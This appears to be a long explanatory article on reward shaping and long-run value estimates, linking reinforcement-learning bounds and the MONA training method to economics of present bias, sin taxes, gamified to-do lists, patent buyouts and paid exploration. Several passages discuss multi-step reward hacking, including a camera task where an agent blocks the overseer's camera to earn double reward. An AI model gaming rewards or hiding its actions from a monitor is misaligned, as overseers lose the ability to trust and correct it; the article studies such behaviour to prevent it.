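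For tasks with two actions, Farahmand proves that the loss is at most a constant times ε^(1+ζ), where ζ is larger when close calls are rarer. If ζ is 1, halving the error cuts the limit on the loss to a quarter. In a simulated walk along a chain of 500 states, with γ = 0.95, he improved the estimates by repeated rounds of computation. Over k rounds, the error fell roughly as 0.95^k and the loss roughly as 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds would leave about 8% of the error and less than 1% of the loss.

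This helps a designer somewhat, but less in long tasks made of many small steps. Putting off an investment by a minute loses much less than putting it off by a month, so the gaps shrink as the steps do, while the values themselves stay as large as before. The designer then has to detect a small difference between two large numbers, and the agent gets many more chances to repeat an error.

### Sharing the foresight between designer and agent

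The designer can get by with a worse estimate if the agent looks ahead a little. For an agent with its own discount factor g, the designer has to supply (γ − g)V\*(s′). Splitting the last term of Bellman's equation shows why this is exactly enough:

V\*(s) = the largest [R(s,a) + (γ − g)V\*(s′)] + gV\*(s′) over the available actions

The part in brackets is the agent's new reward, and the rest is what the agent counts for itself. V\* is therefore the optimal value of the agent's own task as well, and the same actions are best. At g = 0.3, for example, the designer supplies two-thirds of the future value. (Most people give the future some weight, so a subsidy for them may need to cover only part of the later benefit.)

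If the designer pays from an estimate Φ instead, the agent builds when Φ(Built) − Φ(Bare) is more than (3 − 6g)/(0.9 − g).

| Agent's discount factor g | Smallest estimated difference that works |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 3.33 |
| 0.2 | above 2.57 |
| 0.4 | above 1.2 |
| 0.5 | above 0 |
| 0.6 | above −2 |

At g = 0.6 the designer can believe that the building makes the plot slightly worse, and the agent will build anyway.

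The general guarantee improves more slowly. An agent that looks ahead also adds up the designer's wrong payments over its own horizon, so its score for an action can be off by as much as (γ − g)ε/(1 − g). Singh and Yee's bound for errors in action values then limits the loss to

2(γ − g)ε/((1 − g)(1 − γ))

At γ = 0.9 this is 18ε for a myopic agent, 16ε at g = 0.5, 10ε at g = 0.8 and zero at g = 0.9. Most of the reduction comes when the agent is already nearly as far-sighted as the designer. Errors in the designer's estimate matter less when the agent has more foresight, but whatever g is, the designer must still estimate V\*, which covers the whole future at the designer's own discount factor.

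Cheng and colleagues, whose training method makes this exchange, split the agent's total loss into a part from imperfect learning and a part from errors in the estimate. A shorter horizon makes the first part easier to avoid but the second more serious. Their first upper limit on the loss from estimate errors also depends on the largest error in any state. They consider this unsatisfactory because a designer can hardly control the worst error among a huge number of states.

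Their better result is for cautious estimates. They call an estimate improvable if, in every state, some action's immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state is at least the current state's estimate. The true returns of any policy, even a bad one, are improvable. With an improvable estimate, only the shortfall in states that an optimal policy visits can add to the loss. A myopic agent loses at most γ times the shortfall in the state that the optimal action leads to.

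The returns of the expert who never builds, 20 from Bare and 50 from Built, are a cautious estimate. The figure for Bare is 24 too low, and Singh and Yee's bound allows a loss of 216 even after both figures are shifted by the most favorable constant. But the optimal action on the Bare plot leads to Built, where the estimate is exact, so the bound for cautious estimates is zero. Overestimates are more dangerous, because one badly overvalued state can attract the agent from every state next to it, while undervaluing a state can do harm only if a good policy has to pass through it.

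An expert's performance is a poor guide to how useful its returns are as an estimate. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten cells. A small reward lies close to the start on the left, but the best policy always goes right, past a step with a penalty. They halved the agent's discount factor and tried two estimates. The agent failed to find the best policy when the estimate was the returns of a short-sighted policy, but found it when the estimate was the returns of a policy that moves at random. Random movement does even worse than the short-sighted policy from the starting cell, but its returns rise and fall along the row much as V\* does.

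On the plot of land, the ranking of the two experts reverses. A manager who acts at random gets 14 from Bare and 16 from Built. These returns are close because the manager demolishes what it has built half the time. The difference of 2 is below the 3.33 needed, so a myopic agent with this estimate never builds. The short-sighted expert's returns, which differ by 30, work perfectly.

### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

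Foresight can also take the form of a fixed number of steps. An agent with H steps of lookahead adds up its next H rewards, adds the designer's estimate for the state where it would end up, takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. The estimate now enters only after H steps. Each extra step of planning applies Bellman's equation once more, which shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least γ, as Li (2022), in *Action-gap in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out. The bound therefore shrinks by γ^(H−1), to

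2γ^H ε/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, eight steps are enough to cut the myopic agent's 18ε by more than half, but at γ = 0.99, halving its 198ε takes 70 steps.

Sun and colleagues tested this exchange on simulated control tasks, with estimates learned from an expert's demonstrations. In four tasks with continuous movements, including a hopping robot and a swimming one, agents that optimized a single step learned very little because the estimates were too inaccurate. The demonstrations covered only a small part of what could happen. Agents needed a horizon of about 20% to 30% of the full task to perform well. On a simpler task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the one-step agent did well on average. Despite the plot of land example, these results make it doubtful that rough estimates will usually be good enough for a fully myopic agent.

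Farquhar and colleagues propose the same kind of horizon for MONA, under the name M-step myopia. The agent optimizes its rewards over the next M steps plus the overseer's approval at the end of them. Rewards beyond that have no direct influence, whereas a discount factor only gives later rewards less weight. Farquhar and colleagues expect a longer horizon to make the agent both more capable and more prone to multi-step reward hacking. In their camera experiment, a longer horizon was needed when approval was noisier. When M is above 1, rewards beyond the horizon still affect the agent's current action indirectly, because what it will do at its next step depends on rewards one step further out. They call this effect hard to predict, but probably more benign than optimizing for those rewards directly.

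A longer horizon can also make the agent do worse. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with three steps, no approval and one real choice, at the start, between an upper and a lower path. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and collects 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and collects −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 along the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 along the lower one produce these totals. The first agent compares 1 with −1, and the second compares −9 with 9. An agent has to look all three steps ahead to know that the upper path has the higher total.

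This doesn't contradict the shrinking bound, which limits only the worst loss for a given error, so a short-sighted agent can still choose well by luck. Without approval, the designer in effect estimates the value of everything beyond the horizon as zero, which here leaves out a reward of 100 or −100. If the overseer adds the correct value at the end of the second step, the two-step agent compares 91 with −91 and takes the upper path.

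This kind of luck also prevents Farquhar and colleagues from proving that an M-step agent avoids every reward hack longer than M steps. Setting up a long hack might happen to pay off within M steps for some unrelated reason, and the agent could then be close enough to the end to finish the hack on purpose. They think this is highly unlikely in the real world, where hacks that take many steps and still look good are hard to find even for an agent that is searching for them.

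## Paying short-sighted people: present bias and computed point systems

People often act as if later rewards counted for too little, though rarely as if they counted for nothing. Economists describe this with two numbers. A person choosing now values a series of rewards u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β is an extra weight from 0 to 1 on everything that comes later. Economists call a β below 1 present bias. At β = 0, the person is a myopic agent.

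Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort today and brings a benefit of 12 tomorrow, with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. The person values the benefit at 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 and declines. A day earlier the person would have agreed, because the effort and the benefit would both have been in the future, where they count for 6 and 7.2. One of these judgments has to be the standard, and *O'Donoghue and Rabin 2003 on paternalism* (2015), an outline of a paper by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, explains that they treat the preference for immediate gratification as an error and use the long-run judgment.

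If the benefit is b and comes one step later, it is worth δb in the long run, but the person counts only βδb. The part they ignore is

(1 − β)δb

An immediate payment of this amount raises the person's total to δb, the task's long-run worth, so they accept whenever the cost is below that. In the example, the payment is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, which brings the person's total to 7.2 + 4.8 = 12. This exceeds the cost of 10, so they accept.

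Any payment above 2.8 would have been enough here, but the larger payment can be set without knowing the cost. If the task costs one person 11.5 and another 13, the first will accept a payment of 4.8 and the second will decline it, and both are right. The payer can therefore let the person doing the task judge its cost, but has to know b and β. A payer who thinks the benefit is 20 offers 8, and the person will then accept a cost of 15 for a benefit of 12. A payer who has b right but takes β to be 0.8 offers only 2.4, and the person declines.

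Present bias also produces procrastination. Suppose a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 manages the Bare plot of land. Building now is worth −1 + 0.5 × 45 = 21.5 to them, and never building is worth 2 + 0.5 × 18 = 11. But taking now and building at the next step is worth 2 + 0.5 × 39.6 = 21.8, slightly more than building now. Someone who always expects to build next time therefore never builds. A payment of just over 0.3, offered only once, would make them build.

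### Taxing what people ignore

The same sum can serve as a tax. If a snack does harm h one step later, a present-biased buyer ignores (1 − β)δh of it. Adding that amount to the price makes the buyer act as if they counted the harm in full. If h = 12, β = 0.6 and δ = 1, the tax is 4.8.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2006), in *Optimal sin taxes*, study taxes on items like fatty foods, which people may consume too much of by their own judgment. They use a standard model of taxation but drop the assumption that every consumer has perfect self-control. A companion paper, *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, finds that a simple tax per unit, with the proceeds returned to consumers, can generally make people better off overall. It also considers "sin licenses", which get people to decide in advance how much they will consume. Present bias distorts these decisions less because β discounts the pleasure and the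 harm equally when both are in the future.

A government has to set one tax for people with different degrees of self-control. Haavio and Kotakorpi (2007), in *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes*, show that under mild conditions the best tax is higher than the average distortion that self-control problems cause. Knowing the average β is therefore not enough to set the tax.

Estimating these quantities takes a lot of data. *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* combined records of household purchases with a survey designed to measure nutrition knowledge and self-control. It estimated that the best nationwide tax on sugary drinks in the United States was 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce. The best tax for a single city could be as much as 60% lower, because people can shop outside the city.

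### An airplane game with the planning done in advance

A tax on snacks corrects one kind of choice. In *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification* (2016), Lieder and Griffiths tested payments for a longer chain of choices. They computed V\* for a game and gave players shaping payments with V\* as the potential.

Players flew an airplane between six cities for 24 rounds. Each city offered two flights, and each flight had a fixed profit or loss in points. After every flight, the round had a 1 in 6 chance of ending, which makes γ equal to 5/6. The best route was a loop of four flights through Smithsville, Jonesville, Williamsville and Bakersville. It earned 140 points on one flight and lost 30, 70 and 30 on the others, for a profit of 10 per lap. To follow it, players had to accept the loss of 70 on the flight from Williamsville, even though the other flight from there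 lost only 30.

The researchers randomly assigned players to four groups. One group saw the true profits and losses. The other three saw numbers that included an added payment, which they didn't know about. In the group with payments from V\*, the best flight from every city showed +2 and the other flight showed less. The best flights showed 2 instead of 0 because the researchers had shifted all the payments by a constant. Another group got shaping payments from a rough potential based on the distance to Smithsville, the most profitable city. The last group got a bonus of 50 for every flight that brought them closer to Smithsville, with no charge for moving away.

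| Payment added to the true profits | Flights a player had to plan ahead | Median true score per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −18.75 |
| Shaping with V\* | 1 | +5.00 |
| Shaping with the rough potential | 2 to 3 | −5.00 |
| Bonus for getting closer | No amount was enough | −21.25 |

Perfect play would have averaged about 9 points per round. The analysis covered 186 people recruited online, with 40 to 50 in each group. Compared with no payment, the effect size r was 0.48 for exact shaping and 0.30 for rough shaping (by convention, 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 a large one). Exact shaping worked significantly better than rough shaping. The bonus made no significant difference.

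The failure of the bonus is the more informative result, since we would expect people to be able to pick the larger of two numbers. The bonus led players to fly a loop from Jonesville to Clarksville to Smithsville and back, whose flights pay −70, −70 and +140, for a total of zero. This loop earns two bonuses in every three flights, while the best route earns two in every four. After the researchers subtracted a constant from every flight, the loop showed an average gain of about 12 points per flight and the best route showed 6.5, so a player who planned perfectly with these numbers would have chosen the loop. With practice, players in this group became less likely to choose correctly in Jonesville, whereas players in both groups with shaping improved at some choices.

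Players with exact shaping decided in a median of 1.14 seconds per flight instead of 1.72. But players with the misleading bonus were just as fast, at 1.12 seconds, so the speed only shows that the choice looked easy.

The researchers ran a second experiment and analyzed data from 316 people. They divided all amounts by ten, turned them into dollars and gave some players stars with no monetary value. Without help, the median player lost $0.73 per round. With the payments built into the flight prices, the median player gained $0.42. Stars that showed the total of price and payment did about as well, with a median gain of $0.17. Stars that showed only the payment, which players had to add to the price themselves, had no significant effect, and the median player lost $0.50.

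The instructions told players what the stars meant and that they could earn the most by always choosing the flight with more stars, so the stars may have worked as advice as much as reward. The game also tests a slightly different weakness from present bias. A present-biased person may know what the benefit is worth and still give it too little weight, while these players had trouble working out what each flight would lead to. A payment based on V\* can correct both problems.

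### Paying people to learn

Learning a skill is an investment closer to everyday life. In *How should we incentivize learning?*, Xu, Wirzberger and Lieder (2019) had 450 people steer a spaceship repeatedly across a six-by-six board. Players lost 1 point for every step and gained 20 for every arrival. One of the 26 letter keys, different for each player, would take the ship straight to its destination, but players also lost a point for each wrong guess. Someone who kept trying keys until they found the right one would average 154 points, compared with 8 for someone who used only the arrow keys.

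Half the players received "brain points" for choosing between the two methods. Xu and colleagues computed these points from a model in which each failed guess rules out one key, so the next guess is more likely to succeed. A wrong guess loses a point, but the brain points also include the value of the player's improved chances.

Among players who hadn't tried a letter key on their first move, 46% of those with brain points later tried one, compared with 32% of the others. The share who found the right key rose from 15% to 24%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The average score doubled from 24 to 48, but that difference is significant only in a one-sided test. No group received simpler points, so the experiment doesn't show that the computed amounts were necessary.

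### Essays, deadlines and a worthless project

Lieder's team did include simpler points when it moved from games to work. It gave 111 people an online to-do list of five writing assignments and ten days to finish them. Anyone who completed all five earned $20, and everyone else got $3 for each hour's worth of work they completed. Two groups saw a computed value for each assignment, as points or as virtual dollars. The value reflected how much closer the assignment would bring them to the $20, so harder assignments were worth more. A third group got the same number of points for every assignment, and a fourth got no points.

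With computed point values, 85% of people finished every assignment, compared with 56% in the other two groups combined. People given equal points did no better than people given none (54% and 59% finished). Nearly all the benefit came from getting people started. Computed values raised the share who finished a first assignment from 60% to 87%, and 95% of all those who finished one went on to finish the rest.

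Equal points are a weak baseline, so the next experiment compared computed points with points proportional to task length. The list had ten assignments in two projects that took about equally long. One project paid $20 and the other $1, for work that people had priced at about $10.50. The computed points were negative for tasks in the $1 project. 11% of people with computed points worked on it, compared with 33% of those without points and 42% of those with points for length. In the same order, 42%, 35% and 37% completed the $20 project, which is too close to show a difference.

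Points for length failed because they didn't depend on the value of the project. A long task in the $1 project earned as many points as an equally long task in the $20 project. The researchers could assign points better because they had set the projects' values themselves and had asked other workers beforehand how burdensome each assignment would be.

### What a real to-do list requires

In the airplane game, the researchers knew all twelve flights and had to compute only six values. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that exact payments require perfect knowledge of the task and the person's preferences. The goals on someone's own to-do list have no preset values, and the planning problem is much larger.

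In *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2021), the user supplies most of the missing information. They list their goals, with a value and a deadline for each, and the tasks each goal requires, with a time estimate for each. They also enter how many hours they want to work. The system multiplies every time estimate by 1.39, because people tend to underestimate how long things take. It assumes that working has a constant cost per unit of time, that finishing a goal late reduces its value, and that people always finish a task once they start it. Stojcheski and colleagues give the alternative to working, called slacking off, a small positive value that they describe as arbitrary.

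Each state in this model records which tasks are done, so a list of n tasks has 2ⁿ states, which is more than a million for 20 tasks. A standard planning method took about 193 seconds to solve a list of only 16 tasks.

To handle larger lists, the system first plans the order of the goals and then the order of the tasks within each goal. It orders tasks with deadlines by urgency. Tasks without deadlines can go in any order, since the total effort and the final reward stay the same. The system solved ten lists with 800 tasks in total this way in about 191 seconds. On a web server with a 28-second limit, it could handle 5 goals with 150 tasks each, but only if every task had a single possible duration. When each task could take either of two durations, the extra computation lowered the limit to 6 goals with 10 tasks each.

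The shortcut can also miss the best plan, because it finishes one goal before starting the next. Stojcheski and colleagues give an example with two goals of two tasks each. The first goal's tasks take 1 and 3 hours and are due at hours 1 and 6. The second goal's tasks take 2 and 4 hours and are due at hours 3 and 10. Alternating between the goals finishes the tasks at hours 1, 3, 6 and 10, exactly on time. Finishing either goal first makes at least one task late.

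A more serious limitation was the assumption that the user could finish everything on time, which led to wrong points when they couldn't. Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues (2021) removed this assumption in *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning*, but their version needs more input. The user can now break goals into several levels of subgoals, and has to enter how important each one is, whether the larger goal depends on it and whether it has value of its own. In one example, a goal worth 5,000 needs about 505 hours of work but is due in 50. Its best task gets 7 points, less than the 10.11 for slacking off, so the user should leave the goal alone despite its high value.

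Consul and colleagues tested the points on 28 made-up lists, with a simulated worker who always picks the task with the most points. On all 28, the worker earned as much as it would have with exactly computed values. Their system could handle 9 goals with 576 tasks within 30 seconds, though the time grew exponentially with the number of levels and with the number of subgoals at each level. These tests show that the approximation can reproduce the exact solution to the model, but not whether a user was right to value a goal at 5,000.

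### Points in daily life

The Rationality Enhancement Group's *Article about To-Do List Gamification Project in Scientific American* (2019) announced plans to test a to-do list app in field experiments. A later field experiment from the same line of research, *Gamification of Behavior Change* (2024), applied computed points to the simpler problem of getting people to drink water before meals.

Its model represents the strength of a habit as a number s between 0 and 1. Drinking the water moves s a fixed fraction of the way toward 1, and skipping it reduces s by the same fraction. The effort of drinking is 1 − s, so drinking gets easier as the habit grows. The health benefit arrives once s passes a threshold such as 0.9. The payment for drinking, V\*(s′) − V\*(s), equals 1 − s, which exactly cancels the effort. If the maximum is 13 points, a beginner gets 13 for drinking, someone with a habit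 strength of 0.8 gets 3, and skipping loses points.

The size of the health benefit doesn't affect this payment, because the model has no discounting and so the benefit counts equally before and after each drink. The designer still needs to know that the benefit is large enough to make the habit worth building, and has to estimate how quickly habits form, because that determines how large the penalty for a lapse should be.

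Over 40 days, 43 people used a chatbot that gave these points, 48 used the same chatbot without points, and 51 got no feedback or reminders. People who got points reported doing what they had planned 14.7 times on average, compared with 11.6 in each of the other groups. No group got points set by a simpler rule, so the result supports giving points but not any particular formula. Habit strength, measured by questionnaire, rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Once the points stopped, the people who had received them did no better than the others.

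## Subsidies that do not require the payer to know the value

A payer can correct present bias by covering part of an investment's cost, without estimating its benefit. Suppose someone pays a cost c now for a later benefit b but, because of present bias, values that benefit at only βb. (This is the β–δ model with the long-run discount factor, δ, set to 1.) Without a subsidy, the person invests if βb > c. If the payer covers a share 1 − β of the cost, the person pays only βc and invests if βb > βc, which simplifies to b > c, the right test for the long run.

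With β = 0.6 and c = 10, a person without a subsidy turns down any benefit below 16.7. A payer who covers 40% of the cost, or 4, lowers this threshold to 10. The payer has to know β and the cost but does not have to know the benefit, because the person judges it.

The refund also leads the person to choose the best of several investments. After the refund, an investment is worth βb − βc, or β(b − c), to them, so they rank investments by their long-run net value, b − c. Suppose one investment costs 10 and brings 15, and another costs 40 and brings 48. With β = 0.6 and a 40% refund, the person values them at 3 and 4.8 and chooses the second, which has a net value of 8 compared with 5 for the first. With a flat payment of 12 for either investment, the person would value them at 11 and 0.8 and choose the first, even though its net value is lower.

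So a payer can sometimes get someone to invest well without knowing what any investment is worth. But this result comes from the model, not from an experiment, and it assumes a single decision, a cost the payer can verify and a person who knows b.

### Where cost-sharing stops working

If the payer can't verify the cost, the person can exaggerate it. Someone who spends 10 but shows a receipt for 20 gets 8 back, so they will invest for any benefit above 3.33. Effort is even harder to verify than spending.

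A standing offer causes a different problem, since it can lead the person to keep putting off the investment. Suppose the benefit is 12, the cost is 10 and the payer will cover 40% of the cost on any day. Investing today is worth 0.6 × 12 − 6 = 1.2 to the person. Investing tomorrow is worth 0.6 × (12 − 6) = 3.6, because present bias shrinks the cost as well as the benefit. The person therefore waits, and faces the same choice the next day.

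The payer also needs to know the agent's β. With the same 40% refund, an agent whose β is 0.8 accepts any benefit above 7.5, which is too low a threshold, while one whose β is 0.4 accepts only benefits above 15, which is too high.

Costs that the payer overlooks matter more as β gets smaller. If the person bears an extra cost of 0.5 that the payer doesn't share, the threshold rises by 0.5/β, to 10.8 when β is 0.6. When β is 0.05, the person counts a benefit of 20 as only 1, so an extra cost of 0.525 raises the threshold to 20.5.

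The method fails completely at β = 0, because the payer covers the whole cost and the agent is indifferent among all investments, good or bad. On the plot of land, refunds of 3 for building and 5 for demolishing would leave a myopic agent indifferent between building, demolishing and doing nothing, so the payer still has to know which action to subsidize.

Maurer and Scotchmer observe that public and private sponsors jointly support much research. Even patient firms may invest too little in it, because other people get part of the benefit. If a firm captures half of what its research is worth to society, then by the same arithmetic, the government should probably pay half the cost and let the firm choose the projects.

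### Patents, prizes and research contracts

A payer can increase the benefit when it arrives instead of reducing the cost. If the agent gives later benefits a weight of β = 0.6, adding two-thirds to each one makes the agent value it at its full original amount, since 0.6 × 5/3 = 1. The payer then only has to measure the benefit afterward, which is usually easier than predicting it.

A patent encourages research without requiring the government to estimate what an invention is worth. It gives the inventor the exclusive right to sell the invention for a limited time, so the reward depends on what buyers will pay, and a useless invention earns nothing. An inventor who expects large sales therefore has a reason to do the research.

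*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents with prizes and research contracts. A government that announces a prize in advance must decide what to ask for and how much to pay. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) reports Wright's argument that this limits the use of prizes, because governments often don't know the benefits of an invention before it exists, or even that it is possible.

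If the government waits until the invention exists, it has better information but is tempted to underpay, since the inventor has already done the work. In 1802, Eli Whitney sold South Carolina the rights to his cotton gin for $50,000, a tiny fraction of what it was worth. A year later the state stopped paying, sued to get its money back and had him arrested, though the next legislature reversed this.

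A research contract or grant pays for the work itself. The government has to choose which work to fund, and Kremer notes that it can't easily stop researchers from putting in little effort or pursuing questions of purely scientific interest.

A myopic agent won't do research for the sake of a patent, because the sales come later and it gives no weight to later rewards. Making the reward larger doesn't help. An agent that weights later rewards by β needs them multiplied by 1/β to offset the discount, which is 20 at β = 0.05 but has no finite value at β = 0, the myopic agent's case. A grant that pays immediately can get a myopic agent to do the work, but then the government has to judge which work is worth doing.

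### Letting bidders estimate the value

Even a patient inventor earns less from a patent than the invention is worth to society, and the monopoly price keeps out some buyers who would have paid the cost of production. Shavell and van Ypersele study a system in which the government pays inventors and makes their inventions free for anyone to use. They say a principal difficulty is getting the information needed to set the payments, but conclude that letting inventors choose between the payment and a patent is better than offering patents alone.

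Kremer points out that a fixed reward would invite claims for trivial inventions. General Motors could attach a useless piece of metal to a Chevrolet and claim a reward because the car sold well.

His own proposal is to get the value from an auction. Before an invention exists, the researcher may be the only one who knows what it could be worth, but once there is a patent, other firms in the industry are likely to have some idea too. They submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Each firm then does best by bidding what it thinks the patent is worth. A firm that values the patent at 50 but bids 60 might win it at 55 and lose 5, while a bid of 40 might miss a chance to get it for 45.

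The government uses the bids to estimate what the patent is worth to a private owner, multiplies this by a fixed markup and offers the inventor that amount. Inventors can refuse and keep their patents. The government makes most of the patents it buys free for everyone to use, but sells a few, chosen at random, to the highest bidder. Without these sales, bidders would have no money at stake and no reason to bid honestly.

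The markup covers the difference between private and social value. Kremer cites a study of 17 innovations with an average return of 56% to society and 25% to the innovator. He suggests a markup of at least 2, and estimates that 3.33 may be closer for original research. The government therefore needs to know the average ratio of social to private value, not the value of each invention. If one invention is worth ten times as much to society as to its owner, a markup of 2 pays far too little.

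Bidders may also know less than the inventor. Suppose they know only that a patent is worth between 20 and 100, with every value equally likely, while the inventor knows the exact figure. Without a markup, inventors would accept only offers above the true value, so winning bidders would overpay. In Kremer's model, bidders avoid this by bidding 20, and no patents are sold. With a markup of 2, they bid the average, 60, and the government offers 120, which every inventor accepts. Patents then sell, but because the price reflects only what bidders know, an inventor with a patent worth 20 gets the same 120 as one with a patent worth 100.

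Kremer thinks collusion may be the main problem. An inventor could bribe firms to bid high, and they would rarely have to pay what they bid. He suggests basing the offer on the third-highest bid, so that a few inflated bids would have less effect. A later paper, *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts*, instead uses sales to guide the payment, and its model allows for inventors who manipulate their sales to get more.

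An auction after the research is finished still comes too late for a myopic agent. To affect its choice, the payment has to arrive in the same step as the investment. Suppose far-sighted buyers bid for the plot of land at every step, and the agent immediately gets the price that the plot would fetch. Buyers who know the plot's future would pay 45 for a Built plot that they take over one step later, and 39.6 for a Bare one. These prices are the discounted optimal values, so the agent builds, just as it does when the designer pays them. The designer no longer has to know those values, but the bidders do. (A prediction market could supply such prices in much the same way.)

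### Paying people to try something uncertain

Some investments produce knowledge. A customer who tries a camera with few reviews may end up with a worse camera, but their review helps later customers choose. *Incentivizing Exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) studies a payer who wants the best long-run result from a series of people, each of whom chooses the option with the highest immediate expected reward. The payer can offer people money to try a particular option.

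Suppose a known option pays 0.5 at every step. An untried one pays 1 at every step with probability 0.4, and otherwise always pays 0. One try is enough to find out which. With γ = 0.9, staying with the known option is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the untried option turns out well, it is worth 10. If not, the person who tried it gets nothing and everyone afterward returns to the known option, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Trying is therefore worth

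0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7

A myopic person chooses a known option worth a certain 0.5 over a new one with an expected value of 0.4. A single subsidy just above 0.1 is enough to persuade them to try the new option. If it succeeds, later people choose it without being paid, because it yields 1 rather than 0.5.

The payer doesn't know how the option will turn out, and 60% of the time it will turn out badly. The payer only needs to know whether trying it is worth more than 5 on average. If the probability of success is p, trying it is worth 10p + 4.5(1 − p), which exceeds 5 when p is above 1/11. This requires much less than predicting the result, but it is still knowledge of long-run value, because V\* is an average over chance outcomes.

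If the person knows p and the payer doesn't, the payer can leave that judgment to the person too. An offer of 0.5 − 1/11, or about 0.41, makes a myopic person try the option exactly when p is above 1/11. This works because p determines both the person's immediate expected reward and the long-run value to the payer. The payer still has to know how long a success lasts. If a success yielded 1 for only one step, trying the option at p = 0.4 would be worth 0.4 + 4.5 = 4.9, less than the 5 from the known option, but a myopic person offered 0.41 would still try it.

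When there are many uncertain options, the payer can decide which one to subsidize by using a number called the Gittins index, as *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) explains. An option's index can be understood as the certain reward per step that would be just as good as having that option available to try. The index of the untried option above is about 0.87, so trying it is worthwhile even if the known option yields 0.8. The payer computes the index for each option separately and picks the option with the highest index. The subsidy is the gap in immediate expected reward between that option and the one people would otherwise choose, so the payer has to look ahead only when choosing the option, not when setting the payment.

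### How much exploration a budget can buy

One subsidy of 0.1 is cheap, but a payer may have to pay for many failures before finding a success. Frazier and colleagues compare the payer with someone who could choose every option directly, and call the total discounted reward that this person would get OPT. They prove that a payer who spends at most a fraction b of OPT can guarantee a fraction ρ of OPT in any problem of this type if

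√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ

They describe the result as an essentially complete characterization of what a payer can achieve. At γ = 0.9 it gives these limits:

| Budget, as a share of OPT | Reward the payer can guarantee, as a share of OPT |
|---|---|
| 0 | up to 10% |
| 5% | up to 47% |
| 10% | up to 60% |
| 20% | up to 75% |
| 40% | up to 90% |
| 90% | up to 100% |

The hardest cases, which Han and colleagues call "Diamonds in the rough", have a huge supply of untried options, nearly all of them worthless. Suppose a known option pays 0.1 per step, for a total of 1. Each untried option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 25 at every step and otherwise pays nothing. A far-sighted person would keep trying new options until one succeeded, for an expected total of about 2.5. But each try has an immediate expected reward of 0.025, so the payer has to add 0.075 every time to match the known option. Paying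 until an option succeeds costs about 0.75, or 30% of OPT.

With a budget of 10%, the payer can pay on about a third of the steps. The expected total falls to 1.5, which is 60% of 2.5 and matches the limit in the table. The strategy behind the general guarantee works the same way. At each step, the payer randomly either lets the person choose freely or pays for the option that a long-run plan recommends.

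Han and colleagues extend this to people who value money differently. If a unit of money is worth only half a unit of reward to someone, the subsidy has to be twice as large. A shop might infer how much a customer values money from past purchases. Han and colleagues prove that better information about this value never worsens the payer's guarantee.

They also show that payments must depend on what people try, not only on the results. A funding agency may be unable to tell whether a scientist got a result from an ambitious plan or stumbled on it. If the agency sees only results, no payment scheme can in general get people to choose the best options. As with cost-sharing, the payer can do without some knowledge of an investment's value only by observing the investment itself.

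### Steering people with information

A payer who knows more than the people choosing can sometimes get them to explore without paying them. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) considers a website that collects everyone's experiences and recommends what to try. People know that the site has more information than they do, so they may follow its recommendations even if it sometimes sends them to an untested option. This works only if the site doesn't reveal all of its information.

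Bimpikis and Papanastasiou, in *Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms*, give an example with two products. Product A's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 5, and product B's anywhere from −5 to 5. A single purchase of a product reveals its quality. The first customer buys A, which has the higher average quality. A second customer who could see the result would try B only if A's quality had turned out to be below 0, which happens one time in six.

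Suppose instead that the site shows only a recommendation, and recommends B whenever A turned out below 1. A customer who gets this recommendation knows that A is between −1 and 1, with an average of 0. B's average is also 0, so the customer expects to do no worse by following the advice. The chance that the second customer tries B doubles to one in three. With a similar rule for the third customer, one of the first three customers will try B unless A is better than 3.23, so both products get tried about 70% of the time.

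The customers here can be completely short-sighted, because each one follows the advice to improve their own purchase. The site has to plan what to learn and when, and must know things the customers don't.

Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, study how long this takes. The number of customers needed typically grows exponentially with the strength of people's existing beliefs, because people who are already fairly sure are harder to sway with a recommendation. No recommendation can get a self-interested person to try an option whose expected reward is lower than the guaranteed reward of another.

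That is the situation in the earlier example, where the known option gives exactly 0.5 and the untried one gives an expected 0.4. A subsidy just above 0.1 gets the agent to try the second option, but advice can't. Advice also can't get a myopic agent to build on the Bare plot. The agent already knows that building gives −1 and taking gives 2, and it doesn't care about anything a better-informed adviser could tell it about the future.

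## Where a designer can get estimates of long-run value

In MONA, the overseer estimates what an action will lead to. In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a with the largest

r(s,a) + A(s,a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Training credits this sum to that one action and to nothing before it. In a long task, r is often zero until the end, so approval decides most of the agent's choices, as MONA co-author David Lindner explains in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan.

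The formula does not specify where approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues allow a hand-written rule, a model of human preferences, AI judges or even a research project, since training can be paused until the approval is decided. Their main restriction is that approval should not depend on observing the results of the agent's action.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six options, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The camera task shows how they differ. The agent earns 1 for pushing in one box, as intended, but it can earn 2 by blocking the camera first and then pushing in both.

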